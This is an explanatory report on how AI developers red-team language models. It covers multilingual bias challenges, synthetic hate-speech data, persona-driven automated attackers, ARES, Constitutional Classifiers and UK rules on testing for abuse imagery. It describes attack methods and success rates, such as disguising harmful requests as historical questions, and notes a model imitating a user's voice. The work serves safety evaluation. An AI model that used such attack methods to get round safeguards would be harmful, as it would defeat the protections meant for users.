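| Race, religion or ethnicity | 55.6% | 63.8% |
| Wealth and class | 46.2% | 66.2% |
| Country-specific biases | 44.3% | 77.3% |
| All | 49.2% | 67.2% |

IMDA calls these success rates and takes them as a sign that safeguards work less well outside English. But they exclude every answer that participants didn't flag, so they aren't attack success rates in the usual sense. Different people also judged the two sets of answers, with IMDA-affiliated staff scoring those in English and each country's own annotator scoring those in the local language.

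The row for country-specific biases has the lowest rate in English and the highest in local languages. Perhaps these biases appear mainly in local languages, which the models' safety training may barely have covered. Or perhaps the English scorers missed biases that a local annotator would have seen at once. The remedy would be better safety training in the first case and better judges in the second. IMDA could tell the two apart by having the local annotators score the English answers too.

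The harms were often ordinary. When a tester asked in Hindi where a neighbour who cooked smelly food came from, a model answered Uttar Pradesh, a state of more than 200 million people. Another model suggested cleaning sewers and disposing of dead animals as jobs for a man described only as dirty. In Thai, a tester gave a false and insulting explanation of an idiom, and the model repeated it as the true meaning. In English, a model helped the owner of a Tokyo start-up persuade two co-founders to accept a dress code. It used the company's reputation to persuade the man, and inclusiveness and morale to persuade the woman.

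Participants needed only one prompt for 86.1% of the accepted answers. That partly reflects the scoring, which gave three points for success with one prompt and one point for success with three.

Local annotators can also be too strict. In one complaint that IMDA doubts, the model suggested cities in Bihar for a man from Bihar who was looking for a partner. Many people do look for a partner from their own region. Another complaint was that a list of Indian visionaries contained only Hindu-sounding names, but one of the men listed, B. R. Ambedkar, had publicly left Hinduism for Buddhism. When a tester forces a model to choose between two groups, the model may pick the first only because it is listed first, which testers could check by reversing the order.

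In GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk*, an IMDA staff member warns that safeguards that seem robust in English can fail when users switch to another language or script, or use regional slang. IMDA has since held a second challenge with more than 80 participants from 14 countries, but according to its *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026), it tested whether applications leak data. Its results therefore can't show whether newer models are less biased.

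### Carrying hate speech into another language

Developers have far more examples of abuse in English than in most other languages, so it is tempting to translate them. Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues (2023), in *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation*, tried three ways of producing hateful posts in Hindi and Vietnamese:

- They ran English posts through a translation system.
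- They removed the slurs and the names of people, groups and countries from English posts, translated the rest, and filled the gaps at random from lists that native speakers had helped to compile.
- They gave BLOOM, an open language model, five real posts in the language and had it write a sixth.

They then trained a filter on 450 harmless posts, 100 real hateful posts and between 50 and 350 artificial ones, and tested it on real posts. For comparison, they also trained filters on additional real posts. The first two columns of scores below average the results for the seven amounts they tried. The last gives the range for Hindi posts from a different source, which mixed Hindi with English. All the scores are F1, in percent:

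| Hateful posts added to the first 100 | Hindi | Vietnamese | Hindi, different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 64.3 | 50.8 |
| Translations | 84.7 | 63.0 | 41.5–45.9 |
| Translations with local names | 85.5 | 62.4 | 41.7–46.2 |
| Written by BLOOM | 84.9 | 63.9 | 50.9–52.0 |
| More real posts | 87.2 | 65.8 | |

Local names helped a little in Hindi, but real posts helped more. In Vietnamese, all three kinds of artificial post slightly lowered the average. Differences of about a point mean little because the results are noisy. For example, the filter trained on 450 real Vietnamese posts scored 63.3, lower than the one trained on 100.

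The drop of five to nine points on Hindi posts from a different source is more serious. Khullar and colleagues found that adding training data of any kind, including real posts, tended to lower the scores on these posts, so translation isn't the only cause. But BLOOM's posts lowered them much less, which suggests that translated posts are particularly poor training data for detecting unfamiliar abuse.

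In the examples, the translation system spelled out American slurs in Hindi script, though few Hindi speakers would use them. The method with local names replaced one such slur with Bhagat Singh, a national hero who fought for India's independence and an unlikely target for hate. The English paraphrases described earlier often dropped the group under attack, whereas this method adds a target but does not check whether anyone hates it.

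Khullar and colleagues also looked at which words most influenced the filter. In Vietnamese, names and hate terms from the lists accounted for 59% of the influence of the top 20 words, compared with 13% after plain translation. They treat this as evidence for the method. But the filter's average score was slightly lower, so it may mainly have learned to flag mentions of particular groups. Such a filter could block what members of those groups write about themselves.

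The researchers used a small version of BLOOM, and current models would probably write more convincing Hindi and Vietnamese. BLOOM's posts still depended on real examples, and the substitutions depended on native speakers' lists. A good test of current models would compare equal numbers of translated, model-written and native-written posts, and have native speakers check whether each post's target and wording are plausible.

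### Can a model borrow an identity?

One reply to this is that models have already learned a great deal about local prejudice. The tests above support it. ChatGPT could write what a snobbish Korean parent might say about a tutor, and a model in Singapore matched three names to three stereotypes without any prompting. A model that can play the parent could presumably also suggest the scene, so people would only need to tell the attacker model whose point of view to take.

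Deng and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They started with an automated method descended from Rainbow Teaming and had the model also rewrite each attack as a particular character would. Two characters were expert attackers and two were ordinary users, with details such as age, religion and wealth. In other versions, the model invented a new character to suit each attack. Each version produced 2,000 attacks. Diversity here is the word-based score, where higher means less repetition:

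| Character | Attack success rate | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Historical revisionist | 28% | 0.51 |
| Political strategist | 18% | 0.49 |
| Stay-at-home mother | 13% | 0.60 |
| Yoga instructor | 13% | 0.54 |
| Invented experts | 23% | 0.62 |
| Invented ordinary users | 15% | 0.67 |

The historical revisionist character more than doubled the success rate but, like the other three fixed characters, made the wording more repetitive. Inventing a new expert for each attack gave most of the gain in success without the added repetition.

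Giving the model a character is much less convincing as a way of representing people. The words that distinguished the mother character's successful attacks from her failed ones included "homemade" and "mom discreetly", but also "prohibition", "1920s" and "great depression". Few mothers today think about Prohibition. The same theme appears in the successful attacks written without a character, because the original method often disguises a request as a question about history. So the model seems to have added a few domestic details to a trick it was already using.

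A diversity score can't detect this, because caricatures of a yoga instructor and a political strategist may differ as much as faithful portraits would. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the characters can be fairly stereotypical, and that they did not design the method to imitate how people with these backgrounds would really attack a model. The selection step may make the problem worse, because the program keeps whichever character GPT-4o identifies as the best fit for the attack, and a stereotype will often seem to fit best.

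GPT-4o also served as the attacker, the target and the judge. If it doesn't classify the assumption that regional universities are inferior as a prejudice, it won't count an answer containing that assumption as a successful attack, whatever persona it has been assigned. This is a bigger obstacle than a lack of knowledge, because a model may have learned a prejudice well enough to reproduce it and still fail to detect it in an answer.

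In a follow-up, *PersonaTeaming*, 11 professional AI evaluators could write their own characters and edit the resulting attacks. That brings in human judgement, but a professional who writes a character from another background is still imagining someone else's life. To test how faithful a portrayal is, researchers would need members of the group portrayed. Those members and the model could write attacks on the same target. Researchers could then ask other members of the group which attacks seem authentic, and compare the weaknesses each set exposed.

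### The limits of human panels

Human panels also represent people imperfectly, mainly because they are small. The November event in Singapore averaged six experts per country and tested India only in English and Hindi. IMDA acknowledges that such small groups can't reflect the diversity within a country. Rastogi and colleagues had hundreds of participants but recruited them through four universities, so students represented whole regions.

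Even a fairly large panel can include very few members of some groups. Of the 313 participants in *STAR*, 1.9%, or about six, identified as non-binary. *STAR* also recruited fewer Asian and Hispanic men than it wanted. When so few people represent a group, one person's opinion can be mistaken for the whole group's view. Agreement among all of *STAR*'s raters was only 0.50 out of a possible 1, so it would be unwise to assume that the members of any of these groups agree with each other.

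Panels also mostly test what the organisers ask them to test. *STAR* compared its conversations with a sample that real users of a proprietary system had flagged as undesirable. About 30% of the flagged conversations were mainly about advice and recommendations, compared with just over 1% of *STAR*'s. Users may have flagged many of these conversations because the answers were bad rather than harmful, but the gap is very large. Matching testers to the groups concerned does little to close it if organisers tell them to test other topics.

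Religious experience matters too, along with race, gender and nationality. *Red teaming with faith leaders* (Lutz and Weyl, 2026) describes a workshop in which 11 Christian, Jewish and Muslim leaders tested ChatGPT-5. AI companies have begun to consult mental health professionals, as OpenAI did on delusions. But Lutz and Weyl point out that most people in the world turn to other kinds of community support in a crisis, and that many now ask chatbots for spiritual guidance. The faith leaders found harms to communities as well as to individuals. For example, a reply that a psychologist considers supportive could still damage someone's ties to a congregation.

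This is a sensible way to broaden who counts as an expert, but eleven leaders from three related religions can't speak for all believers. Leaders may also see things differently from ordinary members, especially those whom the community has treated badly.

Asking the people most affected by a prejudice to test for it adds to the burden they already carry. Distress rose sharply among the KAIST participants. Rastogi and colleagues paid for a counsellor for the students in Punjab, and about 39% of them used the service. Some may have gone because it was available, but the figure is high enough that developers should budget for a counsellor.

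An attacker model would remove only part of this burden. *STAR* found that group members helped most clearly when they rated hate speech, so they are hardest to replace in a task that requires them to read abuse about their own group.

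## Designs that combine people and models

A developer who uses an attacker model can still have people do part of the work, and what the tests lose depends on which part. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, distinguish jobs a model does alone, jobs in which a model proposes and a person decides, and jobs people do without help. Developers can arrange these jobs in at least five ways.

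### People write seeds and models vary them

OpenAI used this design to test its image generator, DALL-E 3. Ahmad and colleagues describe these steps:

1. Red-teamers explored freely and found gaps in the safeguards against misleading, sexually explicit and self-harm images.
2. Staff chose some of these areas for automated tests.
3. GPT-4 took the red-teamers' prompts as seeds and wrote many more.
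4. A classifier based on GPT-4 checked the language model that passes users' requests on to DALL-E 3. That model had to refuse each forbidden prompt or rewrite it enough to comply with OpenAI's policy.

Staff also have to interpret what red-teamers find, because some of it falls under no existing policy. During tests of GPT-4o, for example, the model sometimes imitated the user's voice. OpenAI then built a check for any departure from the assistant's preset voices. OpenAI could repeat this check easily, but the idea for it came from human testing.

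Seeds written by people can carry a lot of local knowledge, since the writers choose the setting, the target and the wording. A model may lose some of that knowledge when it writes variations of the seeds. The models that Casula and colleagues tested often dropped slurs, and even mentions of the group under attack, when they paraphrased hateful posts. Someone should therefore read a sample of the variations as well as the seeds.

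One practitioner in *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red-teaming inside organisations, argues that human experts have to supply the first seeds when a field has no data or templates. That is plausible for unfamiliar harms but too strong for familiar ones, since Perez and colleagues used a model to generate half a million questions from a one-line instruction.

The main cost is expert time. Ahmad and colleagues warn that smaller organisations may be unable to afford outside red-teaming at scale. Reusable tests spread the expense over later versions of a model, although the tests become less relevant as the model changes.

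### Models explore and people take over promising conversations

Faculty, an AI company, built a tool called ARES for this purpose with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Clarke (2026), in *Beyond manual red teaming*, explains how it works:

1. A red-teamer names a topic.
2. A model writes a batch of opening questions.
3. A model playing the attacker holds a conversation with the target model about each one.
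4. A judge model scores the conversations on criteria such as accuracy, detail and the target's willingness to help, and cites passages to support its scores.
5. The program uses the high-scoring conversations to guide the next batch of questions.
6. The red-teamer sorts the conversations by score and can take over any of them at any point.

Seven biology experts from SecureBio tried ARES on two models, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 32B. Each expert used ARES in one session and an ordinary chat window in another, and the researchers varied the order. Participants generated hundreds of conversations with ARES and a median of five per session by hand, though some of the manual conversations ran to 50 messages.

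Risk scores were generally higher with ARES, but not all the increases were statistically significant. The clearest increase was in the target's willingness to help, which rose significantly for both models. Clarke warns that the sample was small and that readers should interpret the numbers with caution.

Volume alone could explain much of the increase, because a tester who has more conversations is more likely to find a dangerous one. Finding one is useful, but doesn't show that ARES asks better questions than an expert. Clarke also says Faculty has yet to establish whether learning from high-scoring conversations improves the questions, and whether the tool works on models with strong safeguards.

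The experts still preferred working by hand for creative or highly contextual questions, and they had mixed views of the judge model's scores. Clarke gives no separate results for the conversations that experts took over, so the experiment provides little evidence about the step that most distinguishes this design. Faculty also offers the tool to other organisations and has an interest in its success.

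An expert who takes over a conversation from the attacker model can add local knowledge and follow up on a surprising reply. But which conversations the expert gets depends on what the attacker model asked and what the judge scored highly. A developer could reduce this problem by also giving experts some low-scoring conversations.

### People choose the harms and audit samples

In these designs, people decide what to look for, models write and judge the attacks, and people check some of the results. Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) describes much of this arrangement. A tool called PyRIT can write prompts, run attacks and score the responses, while people rank the risks, define new categories of harm and design attacks on whole systems.

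OpenAI gives an example that needs even less human work, based on the automated method of Beutel and colleagues. A person names a broad goal, such as getting ChatGPT to give illicit advice, and models do the remaining work.

That method's results show why audits matter. In some versions, only 3% of attacks achieved their assigned goal, a problem that the overall success rate did not reveal. Someone who read 50 of those attacks would have found only one or two, on average, that achieved their goal, so an hour of reading could have exposed the problem.

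Small samples are bad at ruling out rare errors. Suppose a share p of the attacks that a judge calls failures actually succeeded. A random sample of n of these supposed failures will contain no missed success with probability (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A reader who checks 100 of them at random and finds no mistakes can therefore be fairly confident only that fewer than about 3% of all the supposed failures were successes. In a set of 10,000, that could still mean about 300 missed successes.

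The auditor also has to recognise an error. Someone who doesn't know a local stereotype will agree with a judge model that misses it, however large the sample. Ahmad and colleagues expect recognising errors to become harder in technical fields, because people need more knowledge to assess a more capable model's answers.

Park and colleagues designed a dashboard that makes some of this checking easier. It shows unsuccessful attempts alongside successful ones and keeps both judgements when a person and a model disagree about a response. The four industry practitioners who tried it also wanted to know what the tests had covered and whether an attack still worked after a fix.

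This design uses the least human time per attack, but it still exposes people to harmful text. Microsoft's red-teamers may see a disproportionate amount of disturbing output, and *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends letting them disengage when they need to.

### Reports from real use feed the attacker model

A developer can also start from abuse that has already happened. Staff collect reports from users and investigators, confirm what went wrong and remove personal details. They then describe the tactic or situation to an attacker model, which writes variations. After fixing the weakness, the developer runs the variations again and keeps them for testing future models.

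Parts of this process have precedents. *WildTeaming at Scale* collected real tactics, and OpenAI tested for delusions after reports from users. OpenAI's seven-month delay suggests that a developer would save the most time by investigating reports faster, not by writing variations faster.

The great advantage of this design is that its ideas come from real users and attackers, who have their own motives and language, so nobody has to guess how they behave. But somebody may already have suffered the harm. The reports will also leave out abuse that nobody notices, and may overrepresent people who know how to complain. The design is therefore a poor replacement for testing before release, though it supplements that testing well.

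### Models write the training data and people attack the safeguard

Anthropic used this design to build filters against universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on many different harmful requests. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, divided the work as follows:

1. Some of the staff built systems that generated synthetic data.
2. Others trained the classifiers that serve as filters.
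3. Haize Labs, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute attacked prototypes.
4. Other outside red-teamers attacked the system through HackerOne, a platform on which companies reward people for finding security flaws.

Staff also developed automated attackers, so people did not do all the testing. The red-teaming took thousands of hours.

Anthropic again recruited human red-teamers through HackerOne for the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026). The UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI, the research organisation FAR.AI and two Anthropic staff members tested various versions. Anthropic has also monitored the classifiers on real traffic.

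Having people attack the finished safeguard reduces the risk of drawing the training examples and the tests from the same source, because a human attacker might try an approach that is missing from the model-written training data. The attackers can also concentrate on one clear goal and leave the bulk writing to models.

People join late, though, so their attacks can expose missing local knowledge but can't add it to the original training data. That may matter little when the filter has to stop dangerous technical instructions. It matters more for hate speech, where training on PersonaHate's model-written examples barely improved some existing filters on human-written posts. Outside testing also creates what Ahmad and colleagues call an information hazard, because anyone who discovers a working attack could misuse or share it.

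### What changed when people had help

Park and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of people working alone and people working with models, but did not test models alone. They asked 71 students on one university course, most of whom had never done any red-teaming, to find failures in a shopping assistant. Each student spent 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with three AI helpers, and about half had the helpers first. One helper suggested attacks, another pointed out possible failures, and a third drafted reports.

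| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate per student | 4.0% | 14.2% |
| Successful attacks / all attacks | 11 / 248 | 51 / 310 |
| Attack strategies per student | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Types of failure per student | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Attacks rated high or critical in severity | 14% | 43% |
| Median length of a report | 16 words | 52 words |

The higher success rate is very unlikely to be due to chance, but only 30 students did better with help. Six did worse, and 35 never succeeded in either condition. The increase in types of failure was not significant after a correction for multiple tests.

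Individual students tried more strategies with help, but the class as a whole did not, because the students had collectively tried every strategy and type of failure on the researchers' lists even without help. Large crowds may therefore gain less coverage than the individual averages suggest. A small team could gain more, because four of the strategies were each tried by three or fewer students without help.

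Students may also have learned from the suggestions. When help was available, the attacks they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9% of the time, compared with 4.4% when it wasn't. Students chose when to write their own attacks, so this isn't firm evidence of learning. Six students said the suggestions had limited their thinking, and one began to write in a style similar to the suggestions.

The help with judging results is more worrying. The helper that looked for failures flagged 275 of the 310 attacks, although only 51 succeeded, so at least 81% of its flags fell on attacks that did not count as successful. A flag might refer to a different problem from the one the student was after, but some students also complained of false alarms. Yet the students' reports gave the same type of failure as the helper for 96% of the flagged attacks, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

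The helpers and the shopping assistant all ran on versions of Gemini 2.5, so they may have had some of the same blind spots. Experienced red-teamers might also question the helpers more than the students did in 12 minutes.

*Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (Zhang, Suh and colleagues, 2025) argues that automation should improve testers' skills, leave them with meaningful decisions and let tests adapt to local circumstances. For example, a tool could introduce new workers to disturbing material gradually, or vary prompts that experts have written. It could also redraw a distressing realistic image in an artistic style that still lets a reviewer judge it.

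Zhang and colleagues base their argument on content moderation, not on an experiment with red-teamers. Social media companies automated moderation partly to process more posts at lower cost. Human moderators then faced pressure to keep up, and false alarms could add to their work. The comparison is reasonable because red-teaming also produces far more text than people can read.

The students' results somewhat support the hope that automation can build skill. They also show how people can lose influence while formally remaining in charge. Every student could reject a flag or rewrite a report, but few did. A developer could ask people to record their own judgement before showing them the model's, which would at least show how often the two differ.

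### What each design keeps and loses

The cases measured different things, so these comparisons are judgements, not test results:

| Design | Local knowledge and invention kept | Main loss | Who still sees harmful text | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People write seeds, models vary them | A great deal of both, in the seeds | Details that disappear in the variations | Seed writers and people who check the variations | High at first, then low for repeated tests |
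| Models explore, people take over | Both, once a person joins the conversation | Openings the model never tries and leads the judge scores too low | Experts who read and continue conversations | High, because experts must read many results |
| People choose harms and audit samples | Local knowledge in the choice of harms, but little human invention in the attacks | Errors that are rare or that auditors don't recognise | Auditors | Lowest in human time per attack |
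| Reports from real use feed the attacker | Real users' circumstances and attackers' inventions | Unreported abuse, and the chance to protect the first victims | Affected users and staff who read reports | Little writing, but continuous investigation |
| Models write training data, people attack the safeguard | Human invention in the final test | Local detail in the training data | Attackers and people who check their results | High, with thousands of hours in Anthropic's case |

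Developers have the strongest reason to start with seeds written by people when they enter an unfamiliar country. It makes more sense to let models explore first when the harm is technical and well understood. Developers can also combine these designs, using reports from real use as seeds and having people attack a safeguard trained on the results.

### Dividing 200 hours of human time

Suppose a developer wants to test a chatbot that helps people in three countries find rental homes. The developer has 200 hours of human time and an attacker model that can run as often as necessary. All the numbers in this example are invented. Two hundred hours is fairly generous, since Clarke notes that experts sometimes get as little as ten hours to explore a whole field.

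| Task | Hours | What the time buys |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing harms | 40 | Six local people spend five hours each listing harms, then five people spend two hours each combining the lists |
| Writing seeds | 50 | 200 seeds at 15 minutes each |
| Pursuing leads | 60 | 80 conversations at 45 minutes each |
| Checking the judge model | 50 | Two people read each of 500 responses, for three minutes each |

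Choosing harms comes first because a harm that nobody lists will seldom turn up in the later stages. It gets the smallest share because people soon start repeating each other. The six local people should work separately at first. If their lists barely overlap, they have probably missed a lot, and the developer should spend more time on this stage.

The 200 seeds give the attacker model about 67 starting points per country. If it writes 50 versions of each, the developer will have 10,000 attacks, but still only about 200 basic ideas. Doubling the number of versions would be easy but would probably add little. Another hour of human writing would add four new seeds, which is why this stage gets a quarter of the time.

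Pursuing leads gets the most time because people can respond to what they find and notice harms that aren't on the list. They should take about 60 of the 80 conversations from the highest-scoring ones and choose the other 20 at random from the rest. A judge that looks for rental fraud might give a low score to a reply that steers a family away from a neighbourhood because of its religion, and choosing some conversations at random gives people some chance of finding it.

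The remaining 50 hours go to checking the judge, because every automated result depends on it. Suppose it labels 500 responses as successes and 9,500 as failures. The readers check 200 of the successes and 300 of the failures, chosen at random. If they find no missed success among the 300, then probably fewer than 1% of the responses labelled failures are really successes, but that could still be about 95 of the 9,500. Halving this limit would require checking another 300 responses, which would take 30 more hours that would probably be better spent on leads. If the attacker trains on the judge's scores, some of the checking has to happen before training starts.

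These shares should change with the product. Choosing harms may take less time for an update to a familiar chatbot, while checking needs more time in a language that the judge handles badly. Even with models writing nearly all the attacks, people would still read potentially harmful replies for up to 110 hours under this plan, so the developer has to budget for their protection.

### Material that nobody may create

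None of these designs solves the problem when creating the material is a crime. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that creating, possessing or distributing child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones, is illegal in the UK. A successful attack on an image generator could therefore produce an illegal image, whether a person or a model wrote the prompt.

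The Home Office minister Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote that the law either blocked companies from testing whether AI could produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they did. Developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or whether a fix had worked.

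Parliament has since provided a way to permit such tests. Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences. The regulations may set conditions, require fees and allow the government to suspend or withdraw an authorisation. Without both the regulations and an authorisation, a tester has no protection under the section and a developer has no new right to create the material.

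The provision matters for text as well as images, because the offences it covers include possessing advice on how to abuse children sexually. Hanson's letter also mentions tests for advice on grooming. But the provision covers only activities connected with testing technology, and having a model write illegal examples to train a filter may well not qualify. That would rule out the first step of Anthropic's design for this kind of material.

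The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting or possessing a tool for generating child sexual abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force when the testing power took effect. According to the factsheet, the testing defence could let approved organisations possess such tools to examine them.

When the government announced the plan, the BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology firms and child safety charities would be able to carry out tests. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) described a planned group of experts who would oversee data security, guard against leaks and support researchers' wellbeing. Checking the images is just as distressing for people who have a legal defence.

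Some safeguards can be tested without producing an image. In its DALL-E 3 test, OpenAI checked whether a language model refused or rewrote a request before the image generator received it. A developer could use the same approach here, after getting legal advice on the written requests themselves. The test would show whether the first safeguard works, but not what the image generator would do with a request that got through.
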